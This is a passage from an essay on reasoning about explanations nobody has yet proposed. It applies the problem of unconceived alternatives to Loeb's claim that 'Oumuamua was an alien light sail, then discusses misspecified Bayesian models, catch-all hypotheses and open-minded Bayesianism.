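Van Fraassen's objection shows that a list of explanations may be incomplete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that in fundamental science it usually is. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) describes Stanford's evidence, which comes mainly from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that the features of parents directly caused those of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause the features of both. August Weismann did not conceive that each specialised cell could contain a full copy of an organism's hereditary information. Later biologists accepted these missing ideas, so Stanford can say that they were plausible. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have plausible rivals that nobody has thought of.

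Other philosophers have replied that a scientific community eventually finds things that individuals miss. Biologists repaired the oversights in Stanford's cases fairly quickly, and there are many more scientists now. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends on how the scientific community is organised and how long the theory has been around. As with the missing boom, the absence of a known rival is evidence only to the extent that somebody would have found one if it existed.

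Ruhmkorff objects that being bad at noticing rival theories doesn't show that rivals exist, just as being bad at noticing tigers doesn't show that tigers are nearby. Stanford's sample also includes only theories that scientists later abandoned. If scientists are good at comparing theories but bad at inventing them, an abandoned theory will nearly always be replaced by one that nobody had thought of before. So the sample would look the same whether or not current theories have undiscovered rivals.

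This is a good criticism of Stanford's conclusion about all fundamental science, but it doesn't justify the Holmes rule. Anyone who argues by elimination needs positive evidence that the list of explanations is complete, and Ruhmkorff accepts that defenders of current theories need such evidence too. He notes that if the list probably omits a rival at least as plausible as the best theory, elimination cannot raise that theory's probability much above one half.

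A long search that finds no rival could supply some of the evidence. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that such a search can raise the probability of a theory even without any new observation in the theory's own field. For example, before 2012 particle physicists were confident that they would find some form of the Higgs mechanism because they could think of no other account of their data.

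The proof treats the number of possible rivals as unknown. It assumes that having more rivals never makes a failed search or the existing theory more probable, and that at least some differences in the number of rivals change both probabilities. It also assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals. Under these assumptions, a failed search should raise a person's confidence in the theory, unless that person is certain that there are infinitely many rivals.

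A failed search for rivals may increase a theory's probability only slightly, because it is also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose that a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many, and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are many rivals, scientists fail to find one 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. The theory has a 90% chance of being right if it has no rivals and a 10% chance if it has many. A failed search then raises both the probability that the theory is right and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may raise the second probability more than the first.

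### What astronomers saw

The Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii detected 'Oumuamua on 19 October 2017. It was moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it, so it must have come from outside the Solar System. It had passed the Sun on 9 September and made its closest approach to the Earth three days before the discovery. Within a month its brightness had fallen by a factor of 100, and astronomers last observed it in January 2018.

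Telescopes showed 'Oumuamua only as a point of light, but its brightness varied by a factor of more than ten as it tumbled about every eight hours. *The Natural History of 'Oumuamua* (2019), a review by a team working with the International Space Science Institute (ISSI), concluded that the object's longest axis was at least six times its shortest. It could have been shaped like a cigar or a flattened disc. *On the Possibility of an Artificial Origin for 'Oumuamua* (Loeb, 2021) cites a model that favours the disc at about 90% confidence.

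The most puzzling measurement was of an extra push away from the Sun. At the Earth's distance from the Sun it would have been 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared, about 1/1,200 of the Sun's gravitational pull, and it weakened with the square of the distance. Comets often accelerate this way because sunlight turns their ice into gas, which pushes them as it escapes. To produce this push, 'Oumuamua would have had to lose about a kilogram of gas per second, and up to a tenth of its mass over the whole period. But astronomers saw no tail and detected no gas.

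The ISSI team lists how much of each gas the push would have required and how much could have been present without being detected. Distances from the Sun are in astronomical units (au), where one au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Gas | Molecules per second needed for the push | Most that observers could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 4.9 × 10²⁵ at 1.4 au | 1.7 × 10²⁷ at 1.8 au |
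| Carbon monoxide | 4.5 × 10²⁵ at 1.4 au | 9 × 10²³ at 2.0 au |
| Carbon dioxide | not given | 9 × 10²² at 2.0 au |

The two carbon limits come from the Spitzer Space Telescope. If gas production fell with the square of the distance, as the push did, carbon monoxide would have had to escape at about 25 times the rate Spitzer's limit allows to supply the push alone. Water could have supplied it undetected, since the search for water was much less sensitive. The ice would then have had to contain unusually little carbon. The limit on carbon monoxide is within the range for known comets, but the limit on carbon dioxide is about ten times lower than the level in any of them.

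Loeb adds that escaping gas should have changed the object's spin or given it sudden kicks, and that the push did not stop at the distance where water ice should cease to evaporate. He and Shmuel Bialy proposed in 2018 that the push came from sunlight itself. Sunlight exerts a tiny pressure, which also weakens with the square of the distance. At one au it is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ newtons per square metre on a surface that absorbs all the light, and twice that on a perfect mirror. Dividing these pressures by the observed acceleration gives

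mass per square metre = 0.9 to 1.9 kilograms

A sheet of rock with so little mass per square metre would be about half a millimetre thick. A ball of ice 100 metres across has about 67 tonnes per square metre of cross-section, so sunlight would accelerate it tens of thousands of times too little. Loeb knew of no natural process that makes such thin objects, and suggested that 'Oumuamua was a solar sail, also called a light sail, or something made thin for another purpose.

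The ISSI team objected that a sail would have had to face the Sun throughout, whereas 'Oumuamua's changes in brightness show that it was tumbling. This counts more against a working sail than against a thin object in general. Sunlight would still push a tumbling sheet on average, but the sheet would have to be even thinner to accelerate as much.

### Multiplying to one in a trillion

In his book, Loeb estimates how improbable 'Oumuamua would be as an ordinary comet. He says its shape, rotation and brightness make it a one-in-a-million object. He estimates that perhaps one comet in a thousand keeps a steady spin while losing gas, which brings the figure to one in a billion. He treats the lack of sudden kicks as another one-in-a-thousand coincidence, and arrives at one in a trillion.

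The multiplication is valid only if each factor is the probability of a feature given the features already counted. A steady spin and a lack of kicks could have the same cause, since gas escaping evenly from the whole surface would produce both. If half of the comets with a steady spin also had no kicks, the result would be one in two billion.

Choosing which features to count after observing the object makes the figure more extreme. Loeb also counts it as an anomaly that 'Oumuamua was nearly at rest relative to the average motion of nearby stars, which is true of only one star in 500. The ISSI team answers that the Sun's gravity draws in slow objects more effectively than fast ones, so surveys are more likely to find them. Eight months before the discovery, astronomers published a prediction of the orbits on which surveys would find inactive interstellar objects. 'Oumuamua's closest distance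 to the Sun and the shape and tilt of its orbit were all at or near the most probable values. Its colour was like that of many comets and asteroids. A fair calculation would include these unremarkable features, which a natural object was likely to have and an artefact need not have had.

Another supposed anomaly, the number of such objects, affects both explanations. Finding one so soon suggests that there is about one for every ten cubic au of space. Critics had called this between 100 and 100 million times too many for planetary systems to have ejected. The ISSI team replies that the expected number depends on the unknown way the ejected material divides into large and small bodies. If nearly all the mass were in large bodies, each star would have to eject thousands of times the Earth's mass, but breaking 3% of the ejected mass into fragments of 'Oumuamua's size would be enough to match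 the estimate. The same density amounts to about four quadrillion objects for every star in our neighbourhood, so if 'Oumuamua was a randomly drifting artefact, somebody must have made roughly that many. Its makers might instead have aimed it at the inner Solar System, but that is an extra assumption.

Even a careful calculation could not justify a figure as small as one in a trillion if there was a much greater chance that the calculation itself was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about estimates of the risk of a catastrophe. A report gives the probability of the event on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

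P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and in that case one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times what the report calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

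Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious mistakes. Their historical examples include the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His arithmetic was not the problem, but he left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

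Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis put the chance that one collider would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but the episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in an argument that gives a tiny probability.

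The formula also applies to likelihoods. Suppose Loeb's argument has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and that if it is, one natural object in a thousand would look like 'Oumuamua. The probability of the observations under a natural origin is then about one in 100,000, or ten million times his figure. If an artefact had a prior probability of one in a million and was certain to look like this, the probability that 'Oumuamua is an artefact would be almost 100% using Loeb's figure, but about 9% using the corrected one.

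Allowing for a flaw in the calculation nearly always raises a probability as small as one in a trillion, because the true value could be much higher but only slightly lower. Some very small probabilities can still be trusted, such as the odds of winning a lottery, because the people who run lotteries know how the draw works and can check the results against many earlier draws. Loeb had no sample of interstellar objects 100 metres across to show how often they spin steadily, so he had to take his frequencies from comets in the Solar System, most of which are much larger.

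Ord and colleagues also explain that adding arguments that don't depend on the same assumptions reduces the chance of error. A later safety study of CERN's collider argued first that any microscopic black hole would evaporate, then that a stable one would keep its electric charge, and finally that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. Loeb, by contrast, multiplies his factors together, so a mistake in any one of them changes the product.

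### An unknown prior and an unexplored domain

The ISSI team concluded that all the observations were consistent with a natural origin. In *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Cowie, the philosopher who treats the prior for aliens as unknown, points out that this is a weaker answer to Loeb than it may seem, because Loeb agrees that a natural origin is possible and says only that it is extremely improbable. The team also listed the object's shape, rotation and origin as open questions. It suggested that 'Oumuamua lacked carbon gases because it had lost them during repeated passes close to its original star, but there is no evidence that these passes happened. Cowie thinks critics can still reject Loeb's conclusion, but that they need two further arguments, one about the prior for artefacts and one about natural causes that nobody has thought of.

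An explanation can fit an observation well and still be a bad one. If Cowie came home to the sound of church music, the presence of his grandfather, who loved it, would explain the sound perfectly, but his grandfather is dead. A light sail might account for the push very well, but that supports Loeb only if there was a fair chance of meeting a light sail. Nobody knows that chance. Even if a million civilisations in the Galaxy had each launched one probe like Voyager 2, people would probably never come across any of them. The chance is much better under other assumptions, such as that each civilisation makes millions of large craft.

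Elimination doesn't avoid the problem. Someone might list ten explanations, find serious faults in nine and accept the tenth, even though it would have looked worse than any of the others if examined in the same way. Cowie therefore asks how low the prior for artefacts could reasonably be, and concludes that it could be low enough to make the method unsafe. He cites a 2021 study of how long the main steps in evolution take, in which more than 99% of the calculated outcomes put the chance of intelligent life on a planet of the Earth's age well below 1%.

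A defender of Loeb can reply that if nobody knows the prior, critics can't say that the artefact explanation is worse. Cowie accepts this, but denies that ignorance makes the two explanations equally good. His argument shows only that the case for an artefact is incomplete, not that the prior is low, so somebody with independent reasons to think that probes are common could still find the observations persuasive.

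Cowie's argument about unconceived causes begins with the difference between well-known and little-known subjects. An engineer investigating a collapsed bridge knows roughly which explanations are available, but nobody knows the full range of small bodies between the stars. Loeb stresses that astronomers had never seen a natural object of 'Oumuamua's size that was so long or so flat. In an example she gave Cowie, the astronomer Karen Meech answers that they had hardly studied objects of this size, because they are faint and seemed to deserve little telescope time. The first close pictures of Saturn's small moon Pan showed a strange shape that no theory had predicted, and researchers later explained it with computer simulations.

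This seems to give opponents of the artefact explanation "a blank cheque". Whatever astronomers find, someone could attribute it to an unknown natural cause. The same unlimited flexibility made "aliens did it" a weak explanation. Cowie replies that the allowance is based on experience. Scientists have repeatedly found natural causes for things that seemed to need alien life or technology, and they have yet to confirm an alien cause.

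That answer works only if it limits the probability set aside for unknown natural causes. An unknown cause explains nothing until somebody describes it, so fitting the facts should not count in its favor. The probability should depend on how poorly people understand the subject, not on which conclusion they prefer. Strong enough evidence could then outweigh it. A puzzling acceleration could easily have an undiscovered natural cause, but it would be absurd to say the same of a close-up picture showing bolts and lettering. The probability should also fall as astronomers examine more small bodies, which is why Cowie recommends that people hoping to find alien technology support ordinary astronomy.

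Loeb answers that better data, rather than philosophical arguments, will settle the question. He is right about what would settle it, but 'Oumuamua can no longer be observed, and his case that it was an artefact is an argument about what to conclude without those data.

### Explanations that came later

When Bialy and Loeb proposed the light sail in 2018, several natural explanations that astronomers now discuss did not exist.

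| Proposal | How it explains the push | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Porous clump of dust and ice (2019) | Sunlight pushes an object about 100 times less dense than air | It would probably fall apart when the Sun heated it |
| Hydrogen iceberg (2020) | Escaping hydrogen is invisible to the telescopes used | It would evaporate on the way here |
| Nitrogen iceberg (2021) | Escaping nitrogen is also invisible to them | There would not be enough of them |
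| Hydrogen trapped in water ice (2023) | The ice releases hydrogen as it warms | The escaping gas may cool the ice too much |

Steven Desch and Alan Jackson, who developed the nitrogen proposal, suggested that an impact had knocked a piece off a body around another star that, like Pluto, had a surface layer of nitrogen ice. Evaporation in sunlight would have worn the piece flatter, so this proposal explains the shape as well as the push. But if 'Oumuamua was typical, there must be a huge number of such pieces. Several groups, including one with Loeb, calculated that Pluto-like bodies could not supply enough nitrogen. Loeb and colleagues also argued that cosmic rays would have eroded nitrogen ice so fast that the object could have come only from a young star nearby, and that such stars are too few.

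The most recent proposal in the table, from Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman, needs only ordinary water ice. Over a long journey, cosmic rays would break up water molecules and leave hydrogen trapped in the ice. As the Sun warmed the object, the structure of the ice would change and release the hydrogen, which could push the object without producing a visible tail. Because 'Oumuamua was small, the affected outer layer could have made up much of the object. Thiem Hoang and Loeb replied that the escaping hydrogen would cool the ice and make the push too weak. The disagreement is about how heat moves through the ice, which researchers can study in a laboratory.

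Loeb complains that every natural explanation involves a type of object that nobody has seen before. This is less of a drawback than he suggests, because 'Oumuamua was the first interstellar object anyone had seen. Nitrogen ice and irradiated water ice are known materials, whereas there is no known example of an alien light sail. Since 'Oumuamua was discovered, Seligman and other astronomers have identified more than a dozen "dark comets", small objects near the Earth that accelerate rather like comets but have no visible tail. Some may have a different origin from 'Oumuamua, but they show that it is not the only object that accelerates without a visible tail.

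None of these explanations has won general acceptance, but Cowie's argument doesn't depend on that. They show that the 2018 list left out several candidates serious enough for specialists to argue over for years. Ruhmkorff objected to Stanford that being poor at detecting alternatives does not alone show that there are any to detect. In the case of 'Oumuamua, researchers later found alternatives that the 2018 list had missed.

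### The rocket stage 2020 SO

Loeb's best comparison is with 2020 SO, which Pan-STARRS discovered in September 2020. It too had no tail, and sunlight was pushing it away from the Sun more strongly than it would push a rock. It turned out to be part of a rocket that NASA launched towards the Moon in 1966, a hollow shell with thin walls and therefore a large area for its mass. Loeb concludes that astronomers can recognise a thin artificial object from its motion, even if nobody designed it as a sail.

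This supports the claim that an artefact would account for the push, but it hardly affects the probability of encountering an alien artefact. People had left many rocket stages in orbits near the Earth's, so a lost rocket had a substantial prior probability before anybody measured the push. Astronomers could also trace the object's path back to a known launch. Neither was true of 'Oumuamua. *The Robots are Coming* (2026) draws a more limited conclusion from a similar case, the Tesla car that SpaceX launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018. Existing surveys can detect the car with their usual methods, which shows that they could detect an artificial object if one came close enough.

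### A comet with better data

Astronomers had a much better opportunity to study 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object. A survey telescope found it on 1 July 2025, about four months before it passed closest to the Sun, so they could plan their observations. Loeb soon suggested that it too might be alien technology. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* reports that a 2025 assessment rated it Level 4 on the Loeb Scale, a proposed ranking of interstellar objects by possible signs of technology. The second interstellar object, the comet Borisov, received Level 0. A Level 4 rating means that an object deserves a plan for further tests, and is not an estimate of how likely the object is to be artificial.

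One of Loeb's early arguments concerned the size of 3I/ATLAS. If all its light had come from a solid surface, it would have been about 20 kilometres across, and interstellar bodies that large should be too rare for anyone to have found one so soon. But a comet's cloud of dust also reflects sunlight. *The evolution of exocomets and their source populations* (2026) gives a diameter of 1.2 kilometres for the solid nucleus, based on Hubble Space Telescope observations, which makes its volume less than a four-thousandth of that of a 20-kilometre body. Like the filmed object's speed, the surprising size was inferred using an assumption, in this case that all the light came from a solid surface.

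Observers also found the gases they had failed to detect around 'Oumuamua. 3I/ATLAS released carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and carbonyl sulphide, along with water that probably came from icy grains around it. According to *Prospects for Panspermia via Interstellar Objects like 3I/ATLAS* (2026), the James Webb Space Telescope made the first direct detection of methane in an interstellar object. An ordinary comet should release gases like these, but there is no particular reason to expect them from a spacecraft.

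The comet does have unusual features. It contains a lot of carbon dioxide and methane relative to water, and its dust polarises light in an extreme way. Its unusual mixture of isotopes suggests that it formed somewhere cold and far from its star. Researchers have proposed that long exposure to interstellar space altered its outer ice, which might explain some of the chemistry. These features leave open what kind of comet it is, but its properties are otherwise broadly like those of Solar System comets at the same distance from the Sun.

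Radio astronomers also searched for artificial signals from 3I/ATLAS. Breakthrough Listen used the Allen Telescope Array in California, and *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes another group's searches on several dates with China's FAST telescope. *The Robots are Coming* (October 2026) reports that nothing in the data from Breakthrough Listen and its collaborators suggests that 3I/ATLAS is not natural. Radio silence alone would be weak evidence, since a probe need not transmit. The gas and dust are much stronger evidence because they show what the object is without our having to rule out other explanations.

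More discoveries might show what 'Oumuamua was, though the evidence about 3I/ATLAS does not. *The Robots are Coming* expects the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile to find several interstellar objects a year, and recommends studying each one thoroughly, whatever astronomers' priors. Finding an object early would let them look for nitrogen, or for gas released by warming ice, while it is still bright. The survey's software must first recognise that points of light on different nights belong to one moving object. In tests, it did this almost as well for objects that accelerated like the most active known comets as for those that moved under gravity alone. It failed only when the acceleration was at least ten times greater than that of any known natural object, so the survey could photograph a craft under strong power without identifying it as an object.

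## Assigning probability to explanations nobody has proposed

Astronomers who compared explanations for 'Oumuamua in 2018 could not include the four natural ones that their colleagues proposed over the next five years. An observer can ignore missing explanations, divide all the probability among the listed ones, and update as evidence arrives. If the true explanation isn't on the list, the observer still reaches an answer, often with great confidence.

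### Updating without the truth on the list

Statisticians call a set of models misspecified if it leaves out the truth. Suppose that somebody tests a coin and considers only two models of it. In one the probability of heads is 0.2, and in the other it is 0.9. The coin is actually fair, and it lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. The Bayes factor in favour of the first model is

(0.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰) / (0.9⁵⁰ × 0.1⁵⁰) = (0.16 / 0.09)⁵⁰ ≈ 3 trillion

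If the two models started out equally probable, the person is now practically certain that the coin lands heads one time in five, but only because the other model fits the result worse. The one-in-five model predicted about 20 heads, with a standard deviation of 4, so the result is 7.5 standard deviations from its prediction.

More tosses would make the person even surer. The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about this in 1966. It uses a measure of how badly a model p predicts outcomes whose true probabilities are q:

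D = Σ q(x) × ln[q(x) / p(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. D is zero for a perfect model and grows as the predictions get worse. Berk's theorem says that, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior probability concentrates on the listed model with the smallest D as independent observations accumulate, even if that D is large. For the fair coin, D is 0.22 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, so the posterior probability of the first approaches 1 as the tosses accumulate.

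If two models tie for the smallest D, the posterior may never settle on one of them. Suppose a coin is fair and the two listed models give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. Together, 55 heads and 45 tails multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. In more than a third of runs of 100 tosses, the results will favour one of these two wrong models by at least that much.

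Comparing models can't show that every model on the list is bad, so the person with the coin also needs to check each model's absolute fit. In 1980 the statistician George Box distinguished estimating quantities on the assumption that a model is right from criticising the model by asking how surprising the data would be if it were right. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued similarly in 2013 that, because statisticians usually know all their models are false, they should simulate data from a fitted model and look for systematic differences from the real data. A simulation of the 0.2 model would produce 50 or more heads about once in 50 billion runs.

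The person has to choose which feature of the data to check. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely improbable even for a fair coin, so a low likelihood alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Checking the number of heads is sensible, but it can miss a fault. A coin that alternated perfectly between heads and tails would give 50 heads in 100 tosses, and only a check on the order of the results would reveal the pattern.

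For the infrared film, the probability of a silent object with a supersonic reading was about 1.1% under the three listed explanations together. That is low, but the observer is studying this film because it looked odd, and one like it among a hundred films of ordinary objects would not be surprising. The observer therefore can't learn much about whether the list is complete by checking a single film selected for its oddness.

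### A catch-all without a likelihood

Leaving out unproposed explanations also makes it impossible to come to believe them later, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the example of general relativity. Physicists who had already divided all their probability among older theories would have had none left for Einstein's.

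In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the proposed explanations is true, but advised against giving it a definite number. Its prior is hard to choose, and its likelihood is even harder to determine because it would be an average over explanations that nobody can list or weight. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded in 1990 that scientists should compare their actual theories with one another and not try to calculate the catch-all's probability.

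The observer with the film can still work out how much the missing number matters. O, the catch-all explanation in the example, has a prior of 0.0099. The table shows the results of different guesses about how probable the apparent speed and the silence on the ground are together if O is true.

| Probability of speed and silence under O | N: slow nearby object | C: fast conventional craft | O: none of these |
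|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| 1 | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The probability of the exotic craft (X) stays below 0.07% throughout. The odds of N to C stay near four to one, because O's likelihood doesn't affect them. But the probability of N falls from 80% to 42%, and the probability of O ranges from zero to 47%.

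The bottom row is hard to believe because nearly everything that nobody has thought of would have to look supersonic on film and go unheard. Unproposed explanations presumably differ widely, and many would have produced a slow track or a loud one. If an observer could justify an upper limit of 0.1 on O's likelihood, O's posterior would be at most about 8%. The prior matters just as much. If O's prior were 10% instead of 1%, the same limit would allow a posterior of up to 50%.

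### When small probabilities cannot be ignored

Many Bayesians would have dropped O from the calculation because its prior was below 1%. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows why dropping an explanation for that reason can lead to serious errors.

They imagine an urn with 10¹⁵ balls, filled according to a series of fair coin tosses. The theory that all but one of the balls are labelled A has a probability of about one half, the theory that all but one are labelled B has a probability of about a quarter, and so on through the alphabet. The remaining ball is always labelled Z, so the last theory is that every ball is labelled Z, and its probability is only about one in 67 million. Someone might reasonably ignore the three least probable theories, whose combined probability is about one in ten million.

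Then somebody draws a Z. That result had the same probability, one in 10¹⁵, under all the remaining theories, so the probability of the A theory stays at about 50%. If the calculation includes the Z theory, the probability of the A theory falls to about one in 30 million. Dropping theories that together had one ten-millionth of the total probability made the answer wrong by a factor of about 15 million.

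A theory can be in this danger even if its prior probability is close to one. Fitelson and Thomason also ask what would have happened if every photograph from space had shown a tetrahedral Earth. They start with a probability of 99.9999% that the Earth is roughly a sphere and one in ten million that it is a tetrahedron. The photographs should cut the probability of a sphere to about one in a thousand. If the calculation leaves out the tetrahedron as too silly to consider, the sphere remains almost certain.

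They conclude that an observer can safely ignore improbable or unknown theories only if the observer is certain that none of them makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one theory already in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable. They suspect that neither condition holds for many surprising observations in the history of science.

For the second condition, a listed theory with a high likelihood is not enough if its prior is tiny. A silent exotic craft could have made the film quite probable, but adding it to the list hardly affects how much O matters, because almost all of O's prior lies outside it. It is more useful to compare the largest contribution the omitted theories could make with the total for the listed ones. For the film, O could contribute as much as 0.0099, and the listed theories add up to only 0.0112. O looked negligible before the evidence, but it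 no longer is, because the evidence was so improbable under the listed theories.

### Can anybody estimate the catch-all?

Philosophers disagree about whether an observer may assign a probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the true explanation is one nobody has proposed. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) sets out the usual argument against doing so, which is that nobody knows the catch-all's content in detail, so nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence, and any probability for it is therefore arbitrary.

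De Canson answers that people can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. Suppose someone who has heard of novels and poetry collections, but not of short stories, receives a wrapped book. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a poetry collection. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories failed may expect the current ones to fail too, without any idea what will replace them.

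Ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to understand or assess. A layperson who has heard the names of two theories of fundamental physics may understand them no better than "some other theory", yet nobody proposes to exclude the named theories from the calculation. De Canson also argues that a standard Bayesian can't avoid the catch-all. Anyone who assigns a probability to "novel or poetry" also assigns one to everything else, just as assigning a probability to rain assigns one to no rain.

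This convincingly answers the claim that catch-alls can never be assessed, but it works better for the prior than for the likelihood. A record of failed theories can indicate how often the truth is missing from a list, but not how often a missing explanation would produce a silent object that looks supersonic. Romanovskiy argues, by contrast, that nobody should assign a catch-all a prior or a likelihood. On that view, an observer may include a catch-all with both numbers left open, but doesn't always have to.

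### Making room for a new explanation

Wenmackers and Romeijn, who devised the food inspector case, developed a method they call open-minded Bayesianism, which leaves both numbers unspecified. In their system, a hypothesis is a set of one or more ways of assigning probabilities to the possible evidence. The catch-all is the set of all assignments that no proposed theory produces. This set has no single likelihood because its members have no weights.

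They use a symbol, τ, for the catch-all's unknown prior, and another, x, for its unknown likelihood. If H is one of the listed hypotheses and the sum covers all of them, then

P(H | E) = (1 − τ) × P(H | list) × P(E | H) / [(1 − τ) × Σ P(Hᵢ | list) × P(E | Hᵢ) + τ × x]

Here "list" means that the truth is among the proposed hypotheses. Nobody can calculate the result, because it contains τ and x. But when we divide the probability of one listed hypothesis by that of another, the denominator and the factor (1 − τ) cancel, leaving the ordinary odds. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore usually drop the symbols and state every probability on the temporary assumption that the truth is on the list. They bring the symbols back when somebody proposes a new theory.

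The new theory takes its prior out of the catch-all's share:

old τ = prior of the new theory + new τ

The older hypotheses keep their priors, so the ratios among them don't change. For example, somebody might suggest that the infrared camera's recorder dropped every second frame, so that an airliner flying at 200 metres per second seemed to be flying at 400. Suppose this explanation has a prior of 0.001, taken from O, and would produce a supersonic reading and silence nine times in ten. Leaving the rest of O aside, the dropped frames then have a probability of about 7%, N has 74% and C has 19%, so N is still about four times as probable as C.

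A new explanation can also change which explanation is most probable. Contaminated strips made the food inspector's five positive tests 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen did, so contamination is the more probable explanation if its prior probability was more than 1/3,125 of the careless kitchen's. The five positives still favour a careless kitchen over a careful one, but once contamination is included, they can lower the careless kitchen's overall probability.

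### Evidence that came before the theory

The inspector counts her five tests in favour of an idea she had only after doing them. That seems sensible, but the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that it is hard to reconcile with the usual Bayesian account of evidence. If somebody is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) is 1 and P(H | E) equals P(H), so E can't make the hypothesis H any more probable. Yet Mercury's unexplained motion became some of the best early evidence for general relativity, even though astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years when Einstein completed the theory in 1915.

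Some philosophers, including Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey, replied in the 1980s that the new information in 1915 was that the theory implied Mercury's motion. Wenmackers and Romeijn have some sympathy with this reply but object that it assumes Einstein's theory was already among the possibilities. They give the new theory the prior it should have had before the evidence arrived, then update as usual. The observer had to treat silent exotic craft the same way.

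Nobody can forget the evidence while choosing the prior. Once the inspector has seen five positives, contaminated strips will seem far more plausible than they would have that morning, and if this affects her prior, she will count the positives twice. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest relying on base rates or other objective information. The inspector could check how often strips from the same supplier have been contaminated. Physicists in 1915 had no such record for new theories of gravity, so their retroactive priors would have depended much more on judgement.

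### Will the truth win once somebody proposes it?

If the true explanation is on a fixed list and has a prior probability above zero, a Bayesian's predictions will almost certainly approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this guarantee can fail when the list keeps growing.

In their main example, the coin is fair and somebody has already proposed this, but people keep proposing new hypotheses forever. Each new hypothesis fits all the past tosses perfectly and makes a biased prediction about the next one. A fair coin had only a one in 2³⁰ chance of producing any particular sequence of 30 tosses, so after 30 tosses the perfect fit gives a new hypothesis a Bayes factor of about a billion over the fair-coin hypothesis. Even if its prior is only a millionth as large, it becomes about 1,000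 times as probable. Its predictions soon fail and its probability falls, but after a long enough wait another hypothesis can take its place. The observer's predictions therefore keep moving away from one half, even though the correct hypothesis was proposed almost at the start.

The philosopher John Earman had the opposite worry, that later theories might start with too little probability to stand a chance because each new theory takes part of what is left in the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn answered that the catch-all never runs out, because its probability has no definite value. Sterkenburg and de Heide object that it is then unclear whether taking probability from the catch-all limits the new theories. When they assume a definite reserve instead, they find that the fair-coin hypothesis can still lose to new theories, because these gain so much probability from the data they were built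 to fit.

They solve this by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the earlier data exactly as well as the observer did, so its posterior when it is proposed equals its prior. The priors of all the new hypotheses must also add up to no more than the reserve. They prove that, under these two rules, the observer's predictions about the next toss will almost certainly approach the true probabilities once somebody proposes the true hypothesis, whatever else people propose later.

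Under the rule that gives this guarantee, the contaminated-strips explanation would get no support from the five positive tests, and general relativity would get none from Mercury's known motion. The inspector could still learn the answer by testing the strips on clean water, but nobody can collect more data on 'Oumuamua, so the rule would leave every later explanation of it at its prior probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide also acknowledge that scientists don't normally accept an endless stream of new hypotheses. Scientists look for a new one when the current list fits badly.

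A less drastic remedy is to lower the priors of hypotheses that copy the data, as Solomonoff's universal prior does. "The strips are contaminated" is a short, general claim that somebody could have made before the first test, so it would keep most of its support.

### Should the old odds stay the same?

Economists and philosophers call it awareness growth when somebody comes to consider a possibility for the first time. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule for it in 2013, known as reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that a person already considered, and P⁺ stands for the person's probabilities after becoming aware of something new, then

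P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

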